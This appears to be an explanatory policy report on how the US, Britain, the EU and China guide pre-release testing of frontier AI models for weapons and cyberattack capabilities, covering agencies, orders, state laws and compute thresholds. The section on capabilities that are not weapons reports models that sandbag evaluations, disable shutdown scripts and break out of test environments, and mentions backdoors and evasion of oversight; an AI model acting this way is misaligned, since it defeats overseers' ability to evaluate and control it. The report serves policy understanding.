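# Government guidance on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and offensive cyber capabilities of frontier AI models

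## What the guidance is and who issues it

Governments ask the companies that build the most capable AI models to check before release whether a model could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction or break into computer systems, and to act on what they find. In the United States, the guidance on how to do this is spread across presidential orders, a policy plan, draft technical guidelines, and agreements between individual companies and a small office in the Department of Commerce. Britain has a testing institute, and the European Union has a law.

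As of December 2026, the US government mainly wants models checked for cyberattack, biological weapons and chemical weapons capabilities. A detailed presidential mandate also covered a testing programme for nuclear and radiological weapons until June 2026, when President Trump cancelled the mandate without publicly replacing it with anything comparable. No published presidential document now in force requires developers to hand over a model. The office for developers to contact is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency.

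### The terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Which models qualify changes as AI advances, which makes this definition hard to use in legislation, so individual laws define the term more narrowly.

*CBRNE* stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons or threats. Many documents use CBRN, which leaves out explosives. Testing is often narrower than either acronym. CAISI's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks its evaluators will concentrate on, but doesn't list radiological, nuclear or explosive threats.

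*Offensive cyber capability* is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, or to attack them in other ways. Defenders also need to find weaknesses so that they can patch them, which makes cyber policy harder to write than policy on weapons such as nerve agents. Many people want rural hospitals, for example, to have a model that can find the weaknesses in their networks.

*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools and information already available. In an invented example, if 20 out of 100 novices can finish a laboratory task with textbooks and a search engine, and 35 out of 100 can finish it with the model as well, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A model may provide a lot of chemistry information and still give almost no uplift if the same information is in the library. How to measure uplift well remains unsettled. NIST's *Towards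 Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a first public draft, released on 24 November with comments due by 22 February.

A *safeguard* is any measure that keeps a capability from being misused, such as refusal training, filters, checks on users, monitoring, or protection of the model's weights. Government testers want to see both what a model can do and what stops people from misusing it. In 2024 RAND, a research organisation, likewise distinguished between checking whether a model refuses malicious instructions and measuring its underlying capabilities. Safeguards interfere with measuring those capabilities, so developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

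The "SI" in the title of NIST's draft stands for "Super Intelligence". Agencies must now use that term instead of "Artificial Intelligence" under the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The new term covers exactly what federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, according to the passage quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. Agencies need not rewrite older orders and contracts, according to the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, so anyone searching for American guidance has to search under both names.

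### Advice, orders, agreements and laws

Whether the developer has to do any of this depends on the kind of document behind the request.

Voluntary guidance is advice that developers can ignore without breaking the law. Examples include NIST's uplift draft and NIST AI 800-1, its draft guideline on managing the risk of misuse.

A presidential directive is an instruction from the President to federal agencies, issued as an executive order or a national security memorandum (called a national security presidential memorandum, or NSPM, under the Trump administration). Agencies must carry it out, but it does not bind developers. The clearest example is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which orders the National Security Agency and others to build a voluntary review process for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Under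 section 3(c), the review provisions cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit. The order also depends on available funding and gives nobody a right to sue if an agency fails to act. A president can cancel a directive with a signature, which has happened twice in this field since 2023.

Developers negotiate and sign agreements with the government. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators examine models before and after public release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. A separate set of agreements from the same month concerns the government as a customer. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026),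 a fact sheet, lists Department of War agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified military networks.

Statutes such as the European Union's AI Act and some American state laws bind developers directly and can carry penalties. At the federal level, the White House proposed a national legislative framework in March 2026. Its fact sheet lists subjects including children, creators, free speech and the workforce, but not weapons or model testing.

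The White House Accord of September 2026 fits this scheme badly. Leading companies promised the President that they would work with independent auditors and keep their tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord is voluntary and mostly addresses models that misbehave rather than people who misuse them.

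### Who does what

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into CAISI, and NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's primary point of contact within the government for testing commercial AI systems. The removal of "safety" from the name was deliberate. A few days earlier, Lutnick had said of AI models, "We're not going to regulate it," in remarks quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. FedScoop judged at the time that the primary role looked more or less the same, and CAISI's duties since then support that view: it signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads the unclassified evaluations and helps to write guidelines. After the order on terminology it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or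 CAISSI. The same office appears as CAISI in documents from before that autumn.

The office may not have the capacity its list of duties implies, and developers should not assume it does. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes a unit that reports directly to NIST's director. Its six teams include one for chemical and biological evaluations, one for cyber, and one that works with the companies before release. None of the teams was hiring at the end of September 2026. A November account, Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, reports that the office has no permanent leader, has a budget of $10 million a year, and has published no regular safety assessments since about August. It also says that staff report informally to a White House office. That account is a rewrite of reporting from elsewhere and should be treated with some caution. NIST did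 publish the uplift draft on 24 November, so publication has not stopped altogether.

CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across the government who give it feedback. Evaluators from other agencies can also take part in the tests. CAISI involves them because only someone who is allowed to know how a nuclear weapon works can judge whether a model's answer about one is accurate enough to be dangerous.

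That person usually works for the Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the American nuclear stockpile. The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency inside the Department of War, does the classified cyber work through its AI Security Center. The NSA's director is also National Manager for the government's national security systems, a role that the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out. The Department of Homeland Security has contributed threat information on chemical and biological weapons. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) directs the cyber defence of civilian federal networks and works with the operators of critical infrastructure.

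Outside the United States, a developer will mostly deal with two bodies. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), set up in 2023, tests frontier models and often gets access to them before launch, as AFP noted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator. It supervises the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, so a developer should include its lawyers in discussions with the office.

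### The American documents in order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It introduced the term *dual-use foundation model*, for a broad model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, and directed NIST to develop guidelines for developers. It also called for a separate memorandum on national security. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to end the measures Biden had adopted to regulate advanced models (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*).

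Order 14110 called for a memorandum, which the White House issued on 24 October 2024 as the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or Memorandum 25. The later revocation of the order did not cancel the memorandum. Memorandum 25 is no longer in force, but it is still the fullest of these documents on who should test what.

Section 3.3 of Memorandum 25 divided AI model testing among agencies by classification and type of risk. The AI Safety Institute was responsible for voluntary, unclassified testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for the risk of models acting on their own. It had 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The Department of Energy was responsible for both classified and unclassified testing for nuclear risk. The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified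 tests of how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations.

NNSA had the most specific instructions. It was to seek, also within 120 days, the ability to run automated tests and human red-teaming (in which experts probe the model by hand to find out what it knows), and to arrange the legal and technical means of moving a company's model into a secure facility. It then had to complete an initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. Evaluators were to test the model largely as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that might reveal more of its capabilities. The Department of Energy's announcement, *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, described this role as leading the work on behalf of the whole government.

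Classified testing for chemical and biological weapons was at a much earlier stage. The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had 210 days to draw up a roadmap for it. Among other things, they had to consider how to keep other countries or observers from mistaking an evaluation for weapons development. The Department of Energy had 270 days to set up a pilot project with suitable facilities. Section 3.3 does not mention explosives.

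All of these deadlines fell after the administration changed in January 2025, so they are weak evidence that the agency built what the memorandum describes.

The Trump administration set out its own approach in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan uses the longer acronym, CBRNE, and names those weapons and cyberattacks as areas in which the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks. It recommends that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier systems, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that have the relevant expertise. The plan's recommendations have less legal force than an executive order, but they have had effects. CAISI counts seventeen taskings from the plan and in September 2026 described them as still relevant. NIST reorganised its industry consortium in May 2026 in response to one recommendation and gave it a task group on chemical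 and biological security, as reported in FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

Order 14409 came next, and its review provisions cover only cyber capability. The NSA's director decides, with the help of a classified benchmark, which models count as *covered frontier models*, and developers may then choose to give the government early access. Klare links the order to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws led officials to treat AI-enabled attacks as an urgent problem. The choice of agencies is odd given the Action Plan. Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the process, while Commerce is only consulted, through NIST's director. The order does not mention the Department of Energy or CAISI, the office that is supposed to be industry's first point of contact. The order seems to be still in force, as *Towards Evidence-Based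 Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the policy research group the Federation of American Scientists, proposed ways to strengthen it in October 2026.

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its main purpose is to get AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster, and most of it concerns how the government buys and uses AI. Section 3(f) rescinds and replaces Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", but NSPM-11 does not specify which guidance that includes. The phrase probably covers the framework for government use that accompanied Memorandum 25. It is less clear whether it covers NIST's draft advice to developers, which grew out of Order 14110.

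### What went with Memorandum 25

Klare reads the order and the memorandum (NSPM-11) together as a shift toward more caution. This reading fits the order fairly well, but it fits NSPM-11 less well when one compares the memorandum's public text with the testing tasks it cancelled.

| Task in Memorandum 25 | Agency responsible | Counterpart in the public text of NSPM-11 | Other public basis for the work |
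|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary unclassified testing before release (cyber, biological, chemical, autonomy) | US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | None | Commerce Secretary's designation of CAISI; Action Plan; agreements with developers |
| Guidance for developers on measuring dangerous capabilities and testing safeguards | US AI Safety Institute | None | NIST's drafts |
| Classified testing of offensive cyber capability | NSA | None specific to misuse | Order 14409 |
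| Nuclear and radiological testing, with a yearly assessment for the President | Energy, mainly through NNSA | None | Action Plan's general recommendation; classified testing under CAISI's agreements |
| Roadmap and pilot project for classified chemical and biological testing | Energy, Homeland Security, US AI Safety Institute | None | The same general recommendation and agreements |
| Delivery of all agencies' test results to the US AI Safety Institute within 30 days | Every agency that runs or funds such tests | None | Informal exchange through TRAINS |

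NSPM-11 provides for testing the AI systems that the government itself relies on, to make sure they are dependable and secure. It gave the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and validating national security AI, and it also calls for a test range. The public text does not address whether a member of the public could build a weapon with a commercial model, and the Secretary of Commerce is not among the fifteen officials to whom Trump addressed the memorandum.

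Cyber testing lost one mandate and gained another in the same week, and the NSA was central to both. CAISI's unclassified work continues because it never depended on Memorandum 25 alone. The main gap is in the nuclear, radiological and classified chemical and biological tasks. NNSA may well still be testing models, since NIST's May release describes agreements that support work in classified settings and evaluators from across the government. But the public record no longer shows any duty on the department to test them, any deadline, or the yearly assessment for the President.

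Some of the missing tasks may continue under a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", which NSPM-11 provides for and which is due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. Memorandum 25 also had a classified annex, so the new one is not in itself evidence that the tasks moved there. A developer who needs to know about nuclear testing will have to ask CAISI or the Department of Energy directly.

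The division of labour could soon change again. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the force has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the federal government should play. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the recommendations are due at the start of February 2027, three weeks before comments close on NIST's uplift draft.

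## Deciding which capabilities matter for national security

Frontier models can help with many harmful activities, from fraud to forged images, but governments single out only a few for national security testing. They rarely explain the choice at length. In Order 14409, for example, the White House says little more than that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". More of the reasoning appears in the definitions and instructions of government documents than in their preambles.

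Six reasons recur for treating a capability as a national security concern. The harm could be very large. A model could supply the expertise whose absence has so far kept most people from causing that harm, or it could reproduce knowledge that states keep secret. It could make attacks faster and more numerous, and rival states could benefit from it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them.

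Of these points, the one about expertise has the clearest official wording. Order 14110 defined a dual-use foundation model partly by whether it could substantially lower "the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the draft guideline also known as NIST AI 800-1, still quotes this definition.

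### How the reasons apply to each domain

No government has published a rating of the domains against these reasons, and several entries below are open to argument.

| Domain | Scale of harm | Replaces expertise | State secrets | Speed and number of attacks | Value to rival states | Release cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
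| Chemical | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
| Nuclear | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Radiological | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Explosive | Weak | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Cyber | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The case for treating biology as a national security concern is strong because a contagious disease can spread far beyond where it is released, and because ordinary medical and research laboratories already hold much of the equipment. Lack of skill has therefore been an important barrier to attacks. In the early 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, tried several times to spread disease and, as far as anyone knows, made nobody ill. A model that could diagnose failed experiments might have helped the cult more than any textbook.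 Whether today's models give novices that skill has to be tested by experiment, and a later section covers the evidence.

Chemical weapons also require skill, but they need much more material, and the harm mostly stays near the point of release. International controls also make the ingredients harder to get. Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than a pandemic can kill.

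For nuclear weapons, material is harder to get than knowledge. In the Nth Country Experiment, which the American weapons laboratory at Livermore ran between 1964 and 1967, a few physicists with new doctorates and no access to secrets designed a credible bomb from public sources. They could not have built it without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes an industrial plant that is expensive and hard to hide, and governments guard the existing stocks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute says in its draft that, in general, controls on physical materials may determine the real risk much more than the model does.

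Nuclear capability stays on most lists of capabilities that matter for national security partly because American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it. A developer without security clearances therefore can't safely check whether its model has pieced some of it together. The most likely beneficiary would be a state that already has the nuclear material, or could make it, and wants a better design, while a lone amateur would gain very little.

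The reasons for treating a capability as a national security concern apply poorly to radiological and explosive weapons. Hospitals and industry use radioactive sources, so the material is easier to get than the material for a nuclear bomb, but a device that scatters it would mostly contaminate an area and frighten people. Instructions for explosives have circulated for decades, and a single bomb rarely kills thousands. The better argument for testing what models can do with explosives is that bombings are already common, so even slight help could lead to more of them.

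Offensive cyber capabilities have the most direct path from a model's output to harm. Someone has to carry out a biological protocol in a laboratory, but a working exploit is ready to use, and a model with network access can run it without further human help. One operator can also run many copies of the model at once. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, describes attackers who give instructions in ordinary language and build attack tools that act on their own. The committee also warns that defences based on fixed rules and known samples could fail against attacks that adapt.

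Cyberattacks usually cause financial loss and disruption, although they can kill people if they shut down a hospital or water system. Defenders can also use the same capability before attackers do, and a software patch can reach millions of machines overnight, which has no equivalent in biology. In Order 14409, the White House told CISA to help community banks and local utilities get access to covered frontier models where appropriate, and told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

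Cyber is also where rival states have the most to gain, since they attack one another's networks in peacetime. An intelligence agency may also hold a private stock of software flaws, which loses value when someone else's model finds the same flaws. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. American officials make a similar argument about adversaries' models. The Action Plan treats the risks in American models as a preview of what adversaries will soon have.

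Concern about chemical and biological weapons centres more on terrorists and criminals, perhaps because a state that wants such weapons can hire scientists. Rival states can therefore discuss this concern with each other. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is a Tsinghua University report on the misuse of AI by non-state actors. It draws on discussions that the university held in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. One chapter is about whether China and the United States can contain such misuse.

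Open models cannot be recalled once released, which makes the other dangers worse. TC260 notes that users may remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that the developer cannot fix every copy. How much this matters depends on what other protection remains. If the model turns out to be good at hacking, defenders can use it to find and fix their own weaknesses, though many old systems will never be fixed. For a model that can help novices with dangerous biology, the remaining protection is control over materials and equipment, which is looser than it is for nuclear weapons.

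### What the official lists contain

Five of the documents that matter here come from outside the federal government in Washington.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company decides which risks count as severe. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, gave two examples of severe risk in a separate statement there: a model that helps non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight.

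The European Commission published the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter specifies four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, treats a risk as catastrophic only if the model does something on a short list and a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage.

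China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 also dates from September 2025. TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre issued it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that it is not binding, but they expect China to turn it into technical standards much faster than the United States would. The framework covers nearly thirty risks. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, regulators are to grade risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on the system's intelligence, its purpose and how widely it is used.

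According to the text of China's upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework quoted in Jiang (2025), *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, general training data may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and some systems can also look up further material as they answer. Extremists could use such systems to learn how to design, make and use those weapons. Version 1.0 of the framework had already mentioned access to nuclear and biochemical weapons knowledge, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

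Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. It is not mandatory either, but regulators may follow it when supervising AI products, according to an academic interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The table uses version 2.0 because it is closer in date to most of the other documents.

| Document | Weapons | Cyber | Escape from human control | Other capabilities |
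|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (2023, in force until January 2025) | CBRN: easier design, synthesis, acquisition or use by non-experts | Automated discovery and exploitation of flaws across many targets | Evading control or oversight by deception or obfuscation | None, but the list is only illustrative |
| Seoul company commitments (May 2024) | None specified | None specified | None specified | Each company identifies its own severe risks |
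| Seoul ministerial statement (May 2024) | Chemical and biological, with their means of delivery | Not among its examples of severe risk | Evading oversight, including by copying itself without permission | Manipulation and deception, as ways to evade oversight |
| Action Plan (July 2025) | CBRNE | Cyberattacks | Not among the risks to evaluate; a subject for research | Backdoors and malign influence in adversaries' systems |
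| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | CBRN | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation; automation of AI research as a source of risk |
| China's Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile | Automated attacks | Acquiring resources, self-replication, seeking power | Risks to political content, employment and social order, among others |
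| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | CBRN: expert-level assistance | Attacks without meaningful human oversight | Evading the control of the developer or user | Acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them |
| Order 14409 (June 2026) | None | Advanced capabilities above a classified threshold | None | None |

Every document that names specific weapons includes chemical and biological ones, but the documents differ on the rest. Explosives appear only in the Action Plan, missiles appear only in the Chinese framework, and radiological weapons are missing from both the Chinese framework and the Seoul statement. The two American administrations agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* observed that the plan's concerns would be familiar to experts in AI safety, although the Trump administration avoids that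 phrase.

The wording of a definition can matter more to a developer than the category. SB 53's cyber item covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It appears not to cover a criminal who asks a model for an exploit and then directs the attack personally. The EU code covers both cases because it includes making attacks easier for malicious people. A company that tests only for autonomous hacking could therefore cover the Californian definition but only part of the European one.

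A document's purpose also affects how many capabilities it lists. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft covers public safety as well as national security, so it discusses child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Order 14409 creates a review for one urgent problem, and its omission of biology doesn't mean the government has stopped worrying about it.

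### Capabilities that are not weapons

Four further capabilities appear in some of the lists, and they are there for different reasons.

*Evading human control* matters in itself and because it can make every other test unreliable. If a model can recognise an evaluation and deliberately do badly, the evaluator learns nothing from a low score on biology. TC260 relays industry reports of models that did this, of others that disabled the script meant to shut them down, and of some that broke out of test environments into real outside systems to get a better score. Version 3.0 therefore lists deceiving evaluators and hiding real abilities as risks.

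China has gone beyond guidance on loss of control. Its regulators identified "operational loss of control" as a risk for AI agents in a May 2026 policy, and work has begun on a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to Outlook India. In the United States, presidential orders since Biden's have dropped the subject, although the White House Accord addresses part of it and California law covers it.

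Governments watch *automated AI research*, which does no direct harm, because a model that can build better models could bring all the other capabilities sooner, perhaps before anyone has prepared safeguards. The now-cancelled Memorandum 25 required the AI Safety Institute to test whether models could "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities", as quoted in Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*. In China, TC260 now describes models that show signs of recursive self-improvement and calls for vigilance about whether people can still foresee and control the pace.

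*Manipulation* divides governments more than any other capability. The EU code covers models that could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions. American national security documents mostly leave this out, probably because a government test for harmful persuasion would raise free speech problems. Chinese officials, by contrast, put political content near the centre of their rules. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean column, points out that version 3.0 lists "cognitive warfare" and threats to national ideology among its risks. The list reflects the government's grievances as well as its technical judgement. For example, the column highlights a clause that counts other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off the supply of chips and software.

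*Hidden behaviour in foreign models* is a separate concern because someone may have built a model to harm its users. The model could contain a backdoor, which is a concealed behaviour triggered by a particular input, or it could favour a foreign government's account of events. The Action Plan asks for evaluations of both. These fall to CAISI, which leads the assessment of American and adversary systems, according to the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026). An American company will face this concern mainly if it has built its product on a foreign open-weight model.

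### The objection that the information is already public

Sceptics say that a model trained on public text can only repeat information already available in a library or through a search engine. If so, testing it for weapons knowledge wastes effort.

The official documents already allow for part of this objection. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft applies only to marginal risk, the additional or novel risk that a model introduces. SB 53 likewise excludes risk from information publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore raise the objection within the rules if it can show that the comparison with other sources holds.

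The main reply, made by Gupta and Reddie (2026) in *The LLM Mirage*, is that the risk lies more in help with procedure than in recalling facts. They argue that a model can compress years of expertise, speed up each round of trial and error, and make production easier. They criticise a well-known set of test questions, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, for mostly measuring knowledge, because a model can answer detailed questions about chemistry and still be unable to plan a workable process. They think a test should measure what the model enables someone to do.

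An attack is a chain of tasks, so help with one does little for someone who can't complete the others. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that a model may help with only some of these tasks, and that attackers may already have tools that suit them better.

The objection that models only repeat published information is stronger in some domains than in others. It is fairly strong for explosives and for the basic physics of nuclear weapons. It is weaker for biology, where a novice needs answers about a particular failed experiment that no published source contains. It hardly applies to cyber, because a model that finds an unknown flaw in software is producing new information.

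The distinction also matters for safeguards. Sheehan and Singer report that one countermeasure in China's Framework 2.0 is to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. That could help if the danger is that a model recalls such data, but it would do less against a model that reasons well about procedure or one that looks up the missing facts, a risk the framework also describes.

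### The objection that small specialised systems escape attention

Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, also think that governments are looking at the wrong systems. They say the belief that danger grows with the computing power used to train a large language model is a mirage. One of their examples is the Ukrainian military, which uses modest hardware to run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. Another is a Chinese dataset for training a system to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. They also cite earlier research in which AI built for drug discovery generated thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of them not on official watchlists.

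They also argue that because Washington never defined the "weaponization" it wanted to prevent, its limits on computing power became bargaining chips in trade and industrial policy. Their own definition covers any AI system that someone intentionally uses to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or that is immediately capable of doing so. This definition doesn't focus on size, but it is broad enough to include military logistics and intelligence analysis, so a developer would struggle to turn it into a list of tests.

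The military examples are also weaker evidence against the official lists than they appear. Evaluations of frontier models mostly test whether a member of the public could use one to do something that used to take an expert or a state. An army that trains its own targeting system is a different problem, which arms control and export policy have to deal with whether or not anyone evaluates frontier models.

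The drug-discovery example is harder to answer. Order 14110's definition applied to broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges in a footnote that people can also misuse many smaller, specialised models, which its draft leaves out. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* likewise distinguishes the biosecurity risks of language models from those of biological AI models, which researchers train on data such as genetic sequences. The main risk from language models is that they could give more people access to existing dangers, while biological models could help someone who is already skilled design something worse.

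Defenders of the present focus can reply that specialised tools need a specialist, and that a general model may let a novice operate them. This supports testing general models together with such tools, but it does not address the risk from skilled users. Government rules can also cover small models. Order 14110 set a separate, much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Order 14409 bases its threshold on measured cyber capability and has no minimum size, so a small model with enough hacking ability could in principle qualify.

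Some protection does not depend on evaluating the right models. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) follows its section on evaluating frontier models with one on biosecurity, which includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. A supplier that checks its orders and customers can stop a dangerous purchase whether the buyer took advice from a language model, a specialised biological model or a textbook.

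## Finding out whether a model is covered

Before a developer plans any tests, it has to work out which rules apply to its model. Rules define which models they cover by how much computation was used in training, how large the developer is, or what the model can do in tests. Most laws start with computation because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

The unit is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Lawmakers write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^26 operations is a one followed by 26 zeros, or ten times 10^25.

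| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Training compute | Developer's size | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Reporting above 10^26, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | In the definition of a dual-use foundation model, but not in the reporting line |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Above 10^23, as a guide | None | Must perform a wide range of tasks |
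| EU AI Act, systemic risk | In force | Above 10^25, as a presumption | None | High-impact capabilities, or a Commission decision |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Above 10^26, with later training | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | None |
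| Order 14409 | In force, but voluntary for developers | None | None | Cyber capability above a classified threshold |

### What the laws count

American lawmakers took the 10^26 threshold from Order 14110 and kept it after President Trump revoked the order. Nothing has replaced the order's lower threshold for biological models.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks.

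Revenue matters under the Californian law only once a developer has passed 10^26. As the law firm ZwillGen explains, some provisions apply to all frontier developers and others only to large ones, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue. The law counts gross revenue in the previous calendar year and includes affiliates, so a small laboratory counts as large if its parent company's revenue exceeds $500 million. A start-up that earns very little is not a large developer, even if it spends a billion dollars of its investors' money.

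The first version of New York's law would have covered that start-up. To count as large, a developer had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computation for frontier models, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An individual model also had to cost more than $100 million in computation to count as a frontier model, unless the developer had distilled it from a larger one. An amendment of March 2026 replaced the spending test for developers with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now match California's almost word for word, and neither state has a cost test for models. It is safer to check the statute because some summaries are out of date. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety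 Law* (July 2026) still gives the $100 million cost test as New York law.

Illinois copied the same two numbers into its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Some of its duties, including the safety framework, start only in 2028.

The laws can cover developers based outside these states. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, though it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three laws, as written, reach any frontier developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world.

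In the European Union, the first of two questions is whether the model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. These criteria are only a guide. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the rules even if its training took 10^24 operations, because it can do just one kind of task.

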